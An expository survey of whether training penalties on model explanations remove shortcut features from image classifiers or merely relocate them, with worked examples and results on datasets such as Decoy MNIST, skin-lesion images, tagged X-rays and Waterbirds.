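# Does penalizing wrong-reason explanations remove shortcuts or only relocate them?

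## Shortcuts, explanations and what it means to remove a shortcut

A machine-learning classifier learns from inputs, such as photographs or patient records, that its developers have labeled with the outputs they want. They adjust the classifier's parameters until the loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, becomes small. This procedure doesn't specify which parts of the input the classifier should use. If an incidental feature is correlated with the label in the training examples, a rule based on that feature will also lower the loss, and the classifier may well learn it. Researchers call a feature that predicts the label in training but stops doing so when the data change a *shortcut*, or a spurious feature. A *core feature* is one that the task's designers intend the classifier to use, and it keeps predicting the label when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural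 Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples of shortcuts, including image classifiers that recognize cows on grass but miss them on a beach.

One proposed remedy for shortcuts uses an *explanation method*, a procedure that scores how much each part of the input, or each internal concept, contributed to an output. If the scores show that a classifier relies on something it should ignore, its developers can add an *explanation penalty* to the training loss. This term grows when the explanation gives weight to features that an annotation, the *mask*, marks as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed such a penalty for neural networks in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They called a model "right for the right reasons" only if its implicit rules generalize well and agree with what experts know about the problem. A penalty might produce such a model,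 or it might only change the explanation while the dependence continues somewhere else.

### Two shortcuts in medical data

In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients whose survival depended on admission.

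The most accurate models in that project were neural networks, but the team declined to use them on patients. The team could have fixed the asthma rule, but worried that nobody could tell what other similar rules a network contained. In a simple logistic regression, anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model with one readable curve per feature to 14,199 patients from the same project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Ross and colleagues open their paper with this case, but describe the model as predicting hospital readmission rather than death.

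The other standard example is a public archive of skin-lesion images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Many of the images show a brightly colored patch near the lesion but not part of it. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They identify the patches as color calibration charts. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), who first used these images to test their own explanation penalty in *Interpretations are Useful*, call them band-aids. A classifier that treats a patch as a sign of a benign lesion will be right about every patched image in the archive, but it will miss a melanoma in a clinic that puts a patch next to one. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into malignant images, a standard network classified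 as benign 69.5% of those it had previously got right.

### Why the training data often cannot choose

More careful training on the same data often cannot remove a shortcut, because several rules may fit that data equally well. In a toy problem from Geirhos and colleagues, a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are also smaller, at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore fit: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. A small fully connected network learned the location rule, and its accuracy dropped to chance once the experimenters broke the link between location and shape. Testing on held-out pictures of the same kind would not have exposed the shortcut, since all three rules pass that test.

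D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the general condition *underspecification*, in which a training procedure could return many different predictors with about the same expected loss on the training distribution. The set of these predictors, *F*\*, may contain one that uses the core feature, but the procedure has no way to prefer it, and which one it returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, illustrates this with a borrowed parable in which a father on a motorway bridge points out the sports cars to his son, who concludes that a sports car is a red car.

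In the pneumonia data, by contrast, the shortcut fits *better* than the rule a doctor would want. Asthmatic patients in the records died less often, so a model that ignored asthma would predict those records a little worse. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such structural conflicts from underspecification, where several rules fit equally well. Under underspecification, a penalty only has to steer the model toward one of those rules, and accuracy on familiar data need not suffer. In a structural conflict, the ordinary part of the loss keeps rewarding the model for any remaining use of the shortcut. The skin-lesion archive is probably a structural conflict too, because lesions are hard to judge by eye and a patch indicates the diagnosis without error.

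### Measuring the damage

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data on which people test or use it. Shortcuts lower accuracy under shifts that break the link between shortcut and label. Average accuracy on data like the training data hides this problem, because the link fails in few of those examples. Researchers usually address this by dividing the test examples into groups by label and shortcut, computing the accuracy in each, and reporting the lowest, called the *worst-group accuracy*. Here is a made-up case with 1,000 test images.

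| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch | 450 | 450 | 100% |
| Benign, no patch | 440 | 396 | 90% |
| Malignant, no patch | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Malignant, patch | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All images | 1,000 | 928 | 92.8% |

Average accuracy is 92.8% and worst-group accuracy is 20%. If all four groups were equally common, the same classifier would average 72.5%.

Real gaps can be about this large. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

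The worst-group score can only cover groups that have members. The skin-lesion archive contains no malignant image with a patch. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) follows the usual practice of dividing the archive into three groups: benign with a patch, benign without, and malignant. A good worst-group score over these groups leaves malignant images with a patch, the most dangerous combination, untested.

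### The explanation methods

Most explanation methods examine, in some form, how a model's output would change if something were different. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that attribution methods compare the model's output at the actual point with its output at modified points, and differ mainly in which modifications they try and how they summarize the comparison.

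*Input gradients* measure how the output responds to the smallest possible changes in the input. For each input value, such as the brightness of one pixel, the method takes the derivative of the output with respect to that value. A large derivative means that the output is sensitive to slight changes in the value. Gradients are quick to compute, but they describe the model's behavior only very close to one input, and Ross and colleagues note that they can be too small to be informative far from the boundary between two classes.

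*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by how much that feature changes between the two. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, so they depend on the choice of baseline.

*Grad-CAM* applies to image networks that produce coarse maps, each responding to some visual pattern. It weights each map in a late layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. It then adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part, which gives a blurry heat map over the image.

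*LIME* explains a model's output for one input without using the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or blanking out image regions, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model with only a few nonzero weights to these results, and those weights are the explanation.

*Occlusion* covers one region at a time, typically with a gray box, and records how much the predicted probability changes. Nauta and colleagues point out that the training images contained no gray boxes, so the output may change because of the box rather than what it covers. Filling the covered region with plausible content (inpainting) reduces this problem.

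*Influence functions* explain a model's output in terms of training examples rather than parts of the input. They use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how the output would change if a training example had slightly more or less weight in training.

*Probes* and *concept directions* apply to a network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to detect a concept from those activations while the network's weights stay frozen. A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which the concept varies. Researchers can take it from the weights of a linear probe, or from the difference between the average activation on inputs with the concept and the average on inputs without it.

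### Encoded, relied on, shown

Saying that a network "uses" the colored patch might mean any of three things. The network *encodes* the patch if its presence can be read from the activations, whether or not the output depends on it. The network *relies* on the patch if adding or removing it, with everything else fixed, changes the output. An explanation *shows* the patch if the chosen method gives it weight. One of these can be true without the others more often than one might expect.

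Take encoding first. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on images made of two stacked pictures: an easy one on top, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder one below, such as a coat or a dress. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks went by the digit alone and scored 0% on the worst group of test images in which the two halves disagreed. A faithful heat map would have left the bottom half blank. Yet a logistic regression fitted to the networks' final features could recover the bottom picture with high accuracy in two of the three versions of the task. (The exception had cars and trucks below, which are much harder to learn than digits.)

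A model can even encode information that is left over from pretraining and has no use in its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still read tense from these models with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about equally well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since probe accuracy fell to between 60 and 63% in models that started from random vectors.

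Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in a language model in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They split the activations read by a truthfulness probe into many separate features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The experiment covered only one model and one narrow task, but the direction of the effect agrees with the older results.

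An explanation can also miss features that a classifier relies on. Ross and colleagues joined four measurements of iris flowers to thirty measurements of tumors, so that a classifier could predict the label from either set. Removing the flower measurements at test time cut accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the classifier depended on them. LIME identified only one important feature, a tumor measurement, while input gradients did reveal the dependence on the flower measurements.

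Strictly speaking, a network cannot rely on a feature without encoding it. If changing the patch changes the output, the layers in between must carry some information about the patch, but a given probe may be unable to read it. For example, let *s* be +1 if the patch is present and −1 if it is absent, let *r* be +1 or −1 according to some unrelated detail of the image, and suppose a layer holds the two numbers *r* and *r* × *s*. If *r* is equally often +1 and −1, each number averages zero with or without the patch, so a linear probe fitted in the ordinary way cannot detect the patch. Later layers can still recover *s* exactly by multiplying the two numbers.

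The last possibility is that an explanation highlights a feature the network neither encodes nor relies on. Suppose a photograph has a tiny date stamp in one corner, which disappears when software shrinks the image before the network receives it. An occlusion test that covers that corner with a gray box may still change the output because the box itself is unusual, and the heat map will then mark the date stamp as important.

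### Removal and relocation

*Removal* of a shortcut means that the model no longer relies on it for any input of interest, not only that the reliance has disappeared from the explanation penalized in training. If *f* is the model and *x*(*s*) is an input with its shortcut set to the value *s*, removal requires *f*(*x*(*s*)) = *f*(*x*(*s*′)) for every such input and every pair of values, at least to a good approximation. This condition applies only to outputs, so the network may still encode the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks keep spurious features in their internal representations even after they have learned the core feature well, and Kirichenko and colleagues greatly improved worst-group accuracy by refitting only the last layer, which leaves everything encoded below it unchanged. Fel and colleagues make the same distinction with a model that screens résumés,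 which may represent an applicant's gender so long as its score does not depend on it.

Removing a shortcut does not guarantee a good model, since a classifier that ignores its input also satisfies the equation above. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that general penalties on a model's weights can suppress useful causal features along with the spurious ones.

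*Relocation* means that the penalized explanation looks clean but the output still depends on a shortcut, either the same one or another. Training computes the penalty only at particular examples, with a particular explanation method, for the features that someone marked, and in some versions at one place inside the network, so dependence on a shortcut can survive outside any of these limits.

A shortcut can survive between the training points. Let *s* now be the opacity of the patch, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully visible, and suppose the patch adds 3*s*² − 2*s*³ to the score for "benign". The slope of this curve is 6*s*(1 − *s*), which is zero at *s* = 0 and *s* = 1. Every training image has either no patch or a full one, so the input gradient with respect to opacity is zero at all of them, and so is any penalty on that gradient. Pasting in a full patch still raises the score by 1.

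A shortcut can survive *undetected by one explanation method*, as the flower measurements did with LIME. A penalty on LIME's weights would have had almost no effect on that classifier, although input gradients exposed its dependence on those measurements.

A model's reliance on a shortcut can move to another shortcut. In the skin archive, ruler markings appear more often beside malignant lesions, so a network that can no longer benefit from patches may come to depend more on rulers. For the pneumonia records, Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the curves for correlated features, so deleting the asthma column could leave part of its effect in a column such as wheezing.

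The shortcut can also take *another internal form*, which matters when the penalty applies to a concept direction instead of to pixels or words. Fel and colleagues describe how a concept penalized this way can drift to a different direction, or persist in a nonlinear code like the two multiplied numbers above, so that the probe used in training no longer detects it. In most of the settings they examined, a new linear probe fitted after training could still detect the concept.

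## How a penalty on explanations enters the training loss

To train a network on its explanations, developers must express how wrong an explanation is as a number that changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so that gradient descent can reduce it. Ross and colleagues built their penalty from input gradients, which meet this condition.

### The three terms

Their loss for a classifier is

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( *A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ²

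where *n* runs over training examples, *k* over classes, *j* over input features and *i* over the network's parameters *θ*. The first term is the ordinary task loss, called cross-entropy. Here *y*ₙₖ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to that class, so the term is large when the correct class gets a low probability. The last term is also standard and discourages large parameters.

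The middle term is the explanation penalty. The mask *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if an annotator has marked feature *j* as irrelevant in example *n*, and 0 if not. For each marked feature, the penalty takes the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to the feature's value *x*ₙⱼ and squares it, then adds up these squares. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

Each example has its own mask, because the same corner of an image may hold a gray square in one picture and part of the object in the next. Unannotated examples get a row of zeros and add nothing to the penalty. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since human masks can be imprecise and deletion would also remove features marked by mistake. The penalty already contains a derivative, so gradient descent has to differentiate again with respect to the parameters. Rieger and colleagues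 report that this more than doubles the memory needed for training.

Ross and colleagues penalize gradients on irrelevant features, where the right gradient is known to be zero everywhere. They decided against asking for large gradients on the features that ought to matter because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and they should be small far from the decision boundary anyway. For example, take a classifier with a single feature that outputs *p* = σ(4*x*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a score into a probability. The derivative of *p* is 1 at *x* = 0 and only 0.07 at *x* = 1, although the rule is the same at both points.

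### A two-feature example

Suppose a classifier has a core feature *c* with weight *u* and a shortcut *s* with weight *v*, and gives class 1 the probability *p* = σ(*uc* + *vs*). The two log-probabilities, log *p* and log(1 − *p*), have derivatives (1 − *p*)*v* and −*pv* with respect to *s*, which sum to (1 − 2*p*)*v*. If the mask marks *s*, the example adds a penalty of λ₁(1 − 2*p*)²*v*² to the loss. With *v* = 2 and λ₁ = 1, the penalty takes the following values.

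| *p* | Slope of *p* with respect to *s* | Slope of log *p* + log(1 − *p*) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −1.60 | 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −1.96 | 3.84 |

The penalty vanishes at *p* = 1/2, the decision boundary, where a slight change in the shortcut is enough to change the answer and the slope of the probability is steepest. In their conference slides, Ross and colleagues interpret the summed log-probabilities as a "distance from total uncertainty". That distance is smallest at total uncertainty, so it is flat there in every direction. With more than two classes, the sum is flat only where all classes are equally likely. However, the shortcut's effects on the sum still cancel when the network gives two classes equal probability and the shortcut raises one's score by as much as it lowers the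 other's.

In a linear classifier the gap at the boundary does little harm, because the same weight *v* applies to every example and the penalty still acts on it through the confident examples. A deep network can have a different slope at every input, so it could depend on the shortcut only in doubtful cases, where the shortcut would decide the prediction.

Ross notes that marking every feature, and using only the log-probability of the labeled class, turns this penalty into double backpropagation, a technique from 1992. That older penalty behaves differently. For a class 1 example, its penalty on the shortcut would be (1 − *p*)²*v*², which is *v*²/4 at the boundary and shrinks as the network becomes confident and correct.

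Training can lower the penalty in this formula either by shrinking *v* or by moving *p* toward 1/2, so a network under a heavy enough penalty may become unsure about everything. λ₁ therefore has to be chosen carefully. The usual method is to compare accuracy on held-out validation data, but this is unreliable here because those data normally contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large, which meant λ₁ = 1,000 in most of their experiments. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference to test accuracy, but when λ₁ was far too large the network did no better than random guessing.

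### When giving up the shortcut costs something

The same classifier can be used to quantify the difference between underspecification and a structural conflict, which depends on whether the shortcut carries any information about the label that the core feature lacks.

If the shortcut duplicates the core feature, *c* and *s* are equal in every training example, both +1 for class 1 and both −1 for the other class. The task loss then depends only on the sum *u* + *v*. With *u* = *v* = 2, the correct class gets a probability of 0.982, the task loss is 0.018 per example and the penalty, before weighting, is 3.72. With *u* = 4 and *v* = 0, the task loss is still 0.018 and the penalty is zero. The third term of the loss rises by only 0.0008 at λ₂ = 0.0001, the value Ross and colleagues used. If the shortcut later reverses its sign, the classifier with *u* = *v* = 2 outputs 1/2 for every input,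 while the one with *v* = 0 works as before.

Now suppose the core feature matches the label in only 80% of the training examples and the shortcut in 90%, with independent errors and equally common classes. The best classifier that uses both has *u* ≈ 1.39 and *v* ≈ 2.20, with a task loss of 0.25 and an accuracy of 90%. The best classifier that uses only the core feature has twice the task loss, 0.50, and an accuracy of 80%.

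The penalty can still outweigh the shortcut's benefit to the task loss. At *v* ≈ 2.20 it averages 3.38 per example, so with λ₁ = 1, dropping the shortcut cuts the total loss from 3.63 to 0.50. But a squared penalty never brings *v* exactly to zero. For small *v*, the shortcut lowers the task loss by about 0.26*v*, while the penalty grows with *v*², so a small enough weight on the shortcut always lowers the total loss. With λ₁ = 10, the total loss is lowest at *v* ≈ 0.03.

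For a sufficiently flexible classifier, ignoring the shortcut raises the lowest achievable task loss by the conditional mutual information, which is the information that *s* gives about the label once *c* is known. This is zero in the first example and 0.25 in the second. In the second example, training can therefore lower the task loss by up to 0.25 if the network uses the shortcut in a way the penalty doesn't measure. A linear classifier has only one route from *s* to the output, and the penalty covers it. A deep network has more, such as an S-shaped response like the one to the patch's opacity, or an unmarked feature that is correlated with *s*. When the shortcut only duplicates the core feature, these extra routes can't lower the task loss. The network can reach the same loss with either feature, and which one it uses depends largely on which is easier to learn.

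Penalizing explanations can lower accuracy on familiar images. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes networks trained to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from infected ones. The networks were using the agar gel under the leaf samples. On hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs, a penalty on the background lowered accuracy from 99% to 95% when the usual background was present. When the researchers replaced the background with the average values of the training images, the penalized network scored 82% and the unpenalized one 50%. Most of the four-point loss on familiar images probably came from no longer using the gel. On ordinary color images, the penalty failed to remove all decisions based on the background.

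### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on datasets where they knew of at least two rules that worked. They used a small network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units throughout.

The simplest dataset contains 5-by-5-pixel images in four possible colors. In class 1, the four corner pixels all have the same color, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all have different colors. In class 2, neither condition holds. Either rule is enough to classify every image, so the network can ignore one without losing accuracy. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule at every random restart. With a penalty on the corners, it switched to the top-row rule. The switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated ones. The switch was also gradual, with the network using a mixture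 of both rules over a wide range of penalty strengths.

On the same images, a network trained with a mask that marked everything except the corners reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, while a network without a mask needed almost 10,000. Marking only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways while four corners can match in only four.

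Iris-Cancer, the dataset of flower and tumor measurements, has only 100 examples, so the results are averages over 350 random splits into training and test data. Without the penalty, removing the flower measurements lowered the network's accuracy by 11 points. After training with a penalty on those measurements, the network scored almost exactly the same with and without them.

The best-known test is Decoy MNIST, which adds a gray square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the shade of the square depends on the digit (255 − 25*y* for digit *y*, where 0 is black and 255 is white). In the test images, the shade is random. Without squares, the network scored 98% in training and 96% on the test. With squares, it scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the mask marked the squares, test accuracy returned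 to 96%.

Giving up this shortcut lowers training accuracy slightly, from 99.6% to 98%. The recovery is more than a change in the heat map, because the test images vary the shade independently of the digit, and a network that still relied on the shade would have misclassified many of them. However, the conditions were favorable because the square never overlaps the digit, it has few possible locations, and the mask was exact for every image.

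### Penalizing each rule in turn

Writing an exact mask requires already knowing what the shortcut is. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called "find another explanation". They first train a network without a mask. For each training example, they then add to a mask every feature whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one. They train a second network with a penalty on the masked features, add the features with its largest gradients to the mask, train a third network, and so on until accuracy collapses or the explanations stop changing. A domain expert then picks the network with the most sensible reasons.

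On the color images, the first network found the corner rule, the second found the top-row rule, and the third learned nothing, as expected for a dataset with two rules. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flowers. Later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy, so giving up the flowers also made the training data harder to fit. On Decoy MNIST, one round recovered the baseline accuracy without human annotation. By the last round, though, some networks were relying on the gray squares again, probably because the mask by then covered much of the digit, which left little advantage in avoiding the squares.

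The procedure fails in the duplicate case from the two-feature example, where a network spreads its weight over both features. Ross demonstrates this with points in a plane, one class in the upper right quadrant and the other in the lower left. A horizontal or a vertical boundary would separate them, but the first network draws a diagonal one. Both features then have large gradients everywhere, so the mask immediately covers both, and every later network gets the same uniform penalty. Ross instead trains several networks at the same time and penalizes the similarity between their gradients, measured by the squared cosine of the angle between them. Of two networks trained this way, one found the horizontal boundary and the other the vertical.

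### Penalties on other explanations

Later methods keep the task loss but replace the quantity inside the second term. The new quantity determines which kinds of dependence the penalty can detect.

*GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) penalizes gradients outside the diseased tissue that experts had outlined on medical scans. One version uses the gradient of the score for "unhealthy". The other uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, on the grounds that a change affecting both equally does no harm. In the two-feature example this difference is *uc* + *vs*, so its slope in *s* is *v* however confident the classifier is, and the gap at the decision boundary closes. The penalty is also proportional to the size of *v* instead of its square, so in the costly case above, any penalty weight greater than 0.26 would bring *v* to exactly zero. On real scans, with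 64 or 128 training images, a score for ranking sick above healthy patients (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) rose by 0.007 to 0.027 on three datasets and fell by 0.028 on brain tumors. These changes are about as large as the variation between random seeds, or smaller.

Schramowski and colleagues kept the formula almost unchanged, but took the gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses, instead of the input pixels. This layer represents larger visual patterns, and computing the gradients takes less work. But each cell of the layer covers a sizable part of the image and receives information from its surroundings, so a small gradient in the cell over the shortcut doesn't rule out that a neighboring cell passes on information about the shortcut.

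The two penalties above measure slopes, whereas CDEP, the penalty of Rieger and colleagues, measures how much a chosen group of features contributes to each class score. It computes this contribution by contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's activations into a part due to the group and a remainder, and carries both parts forward through the network. In the two-feature classifier, the shortcut's contribution is *vs*. The penalty is the absolute difference between the contribution and a target, which is zero for a shortcut such as a skin patch. Training needs no second derivative because a forward pass yields the contributions.

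Scoring groups of pixels also makes it possible to penalize a shortcut that has no fixed location. Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own color in training and inverted the colors in the test. A single pixel can reveal the color but not the shape, so they penalized the contributions of single pixels and not those of larger groups. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, where guessing gives 10%. A penalty on input gradients left it at 0.2%. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut has a fixed location, the two penalties did about equally well.

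Influence functions trace the model's output on a test example back to the training data, so a penalty based on them takes the training process into account. *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) simplifies them for use in a penalty. It drops the factor for the test example, because test data aren't available during training, and replaces the inverse of the loss's curvature matrix with the identity matrix. This leaves the derivative, with respect to each input feature, of the gradient by which the example updates the parameters. The penalty (RBR) multiplies this derivative by the input gradient and squares the product, so a marked feature counts only if it affects both the output and what the model learns from the example. Confident, correct examples therefore contribute very little. In the duplicate example with *u* = *v* = 2, the input-gradient penalty is 3.72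 and RBR is about 0.01. Like the input-gradient penalty, RBR is zero at *p* = 1/2.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, rewarded attention to the right regions, an option that Ross and colleagues had rejected. Their networks answer questions about photographs but tend to guess from the wording, for instance that bananas are yellow. About 6% of the training data had maps of the image regions that people needed to see to answer. The method computes how strongly the score of the correct answer depends on each region. For every pair of regions that the network and the people rank in opposite order, it adds the difference between the network's two values to the loss. Ranking avoids having to decide how large a gradient should be. But if the fruit has an importance of 0.7 and the market stall behind it 0.6, the order is right and the pair adds nothing to the loss, even though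 the answer still depends heavily on the stall.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried to align the network's attention weights, which set how much of each region is passed on, with the human maps. The attention became more human-like, but the network did not rely less on wording, because its later layers did not have to use what the attention had selected. Gradients of the answer's score also depend on those later layers.

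The last variant, from Viviano, Simpson and colleagues' *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), compares each image with a copy in which the pixels outside the relevant region are shuffled at random. It penalizes the distance between the activations that the two images produce in a late layer. If these activations are identical, all later layers receive the same input, so the output must be identical too. The penalty thus responds to a large change in the background, whereas a gradient describes only a tiny one. It is stricter than necessary because it also penalizes a network that encodes the background without relying on it. It also tests only one kind of change. Shuffling destroys shapes but roughly preserves the mix of light and dark pixels, so a network could still use the background's overall brightness with little penalty.

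These quantities differ greatly in size, so each needs its own weight. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network on Decoy MNIST with five penalties. For the human-attention method, they replaced the ranking with a simpler squared distance between the Grad-CAM map and a mask of the digit.

| Quantity in the penalty | Weight | Training time (seconds) |
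|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96 |
| Input gradient | 10 | 492 |
| Grad-CAM map | 1 | 291 |
| Influence function times input gradient | 100,000 | 1,009 |
| Contextual decomposition | 1,000,000 | 451 |
| Distance from the mask of the digit | 1,000 | 286 |

Friedrich and colleagues chose each penalty's weight based on the model's accuracy on test images in which the gray square no longer indicated the digit. Developers who haven't identified the shortcut don't have such images. They would have to use a rule of thumb, such as balancing the two loss terms. Several of these penalties made training unstable when the balance was wrong.

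## Accuracy under distribution shift after training with explanation penalties

On Decoy MNIST, explanation penalties restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the gray squares. Results on other datasets vary much more and depend heavily on whether the shortcut occupies its own part of the image. A mask can cover a text tag in the corner of an X-ray, but not the effect of the machine's exposure setting, which changes every pixel, including the ones a doctor would look at.

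Most of the evidence dates from 2019 to 2023 and comes from networks that are small by current standards. A method from 2026 gets better results, but much of its gain comes from balancing the training data.

### Tags and patches in a known place

Viviano and colleagues tested the common assumption that networks which generalize well have heat maps centered on the right features, and they expected to confirm it. They compared ordinary training of an 18-layer image network with training under GradMask, under the original gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, and under their own penalty on the difference in activations between an image and a copy with a shuffled background. They also tried an adversarial variant, in which a second network learns to detect from the activations whether the background was shuffled, and the first network learns to prevent this. The simplest alternative, masked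 training, has no penalty and trains the network on the copies with shuffled backgrounds.

The first dataset has 500 synthetic training images, each with one or two crosses in random positions. The task is to tell one cross from two. Images with one cross also have a small box in the bottom left corner, and images with two have it in the bottom right. In the test images, the box is on the other side. The measure is AUC, the chance that a random image from one class gets a higher score than a random image from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a network that relies only on the box gets 0.

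The ordinary network scored 0. Masked training and the activation-difference penalty both produced networks that could count crosses, as did the adversarial variant, though with more difficulty. The two gradient penalties also kept the network from relying on the box, but their training was unstable and never reached the best scores.

In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2024), Zhang, Williams and Toni added shortcuts to real X-rays by putting text tags in the corners, like those that hospitals print on their images. In 5,232 chest X-rays of children, healthy patients got "ABC" and patients with pneumonia got "XYZ". In 8,260 knee X-rays, each of five grades of arthritis had its own tag. They trained three standard image networks with the original gradient penalty and with RBR, the penalty based on influence functions. They then swapped or shuffled the tags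 in the test images and measured how much worse the networks did.

Both penalties worked on handwritten digits with gray squares. On the chest X-rays, the gradient penalty failed with DenseNet-121 and RBR failed with VGG-16, two of the three networks. Both networks were accurate when the tags matched the diagnosis but much less accurate after the swap. On the knee X-rays, the networks still clearly depended on the tags under either penalty.

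The conditions were about as easy as they could be, since the masks were exact, the tags always sat in a corner, and Zhang and colleagues tuned the penalty weights on validation images with permuted tags. For the gradient penalty on chest X-rays, they report a weight of 10⁻⁷ for DenseNet-121, the one network where the penalty failed, and 10⁻³ for the other two. The tuning may have nearly turned the penalty off in DenseNet-121, perhaps because stronger penalties did more harm than good.

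The paper's own method penalizes the size of the activations at the tag's location in several layers, using a mask shrunk to each layer's size and widened slightly. If those activations are close to zero for every tag, later layers receive almost the same input whichever tag is there. The penalty therefore limits the effect of a full swap from one tag to another. After the swap, all three networks kept their accuracy on the chest X-rays and nearly all of it on the knees. On ResNet-18, training was also about three times as fast as with the gradient penalty, because the method needs no second derivatives.

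The method still requires locating the tag. To replace human-drawn masks with automatic ones, Zhang and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on a small set of X-rays without tags, only 1% as large as the main set, and masked the regions to which the teacher's output was least sensitive. This worked on the chest X-rays. On the knee X-rays, only one of the three networks stayed accurate, and it still depended somewhat on the tags. Randomly drawn masks left two of the three networks dependent on the tags even on the chest X-rays. Masking a larger area did not compensate for poor placement, and sometimes made the dependence worse.

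### Backgrounds

A background also has a location, but it fills most of the image and surrounds the object. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph shows a waterbird over water or a landbird over land, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often over land and water.

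They drew boxes around the birds in only 1% of the training images and compared two ways of using them. The first rewards the network for the share of its positive attribution that falls inside the box. The second trains the network to produce a heat map that fills the box evenly. They used B-cos networks, in which each output is by design a sum of pixel contributions, so the explanations should be more faithful than most.

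| Training | Waterbirds on land (worst group) | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| Share of attribution inside the box | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Heat map that fills the box | 51.1% | 69.5% |

The penalty raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by almost 13 points, to 56.1%, which is a large gain from so few annotated boxes. But with only two classes, random guessing would get 50% of these images right, so the background was still misleading the network in a large share of them. The penalty also helped when Rao and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to recognize the background and ignore the bird. Accuracy on the worst group then rose from 56.6% to 62.8%.

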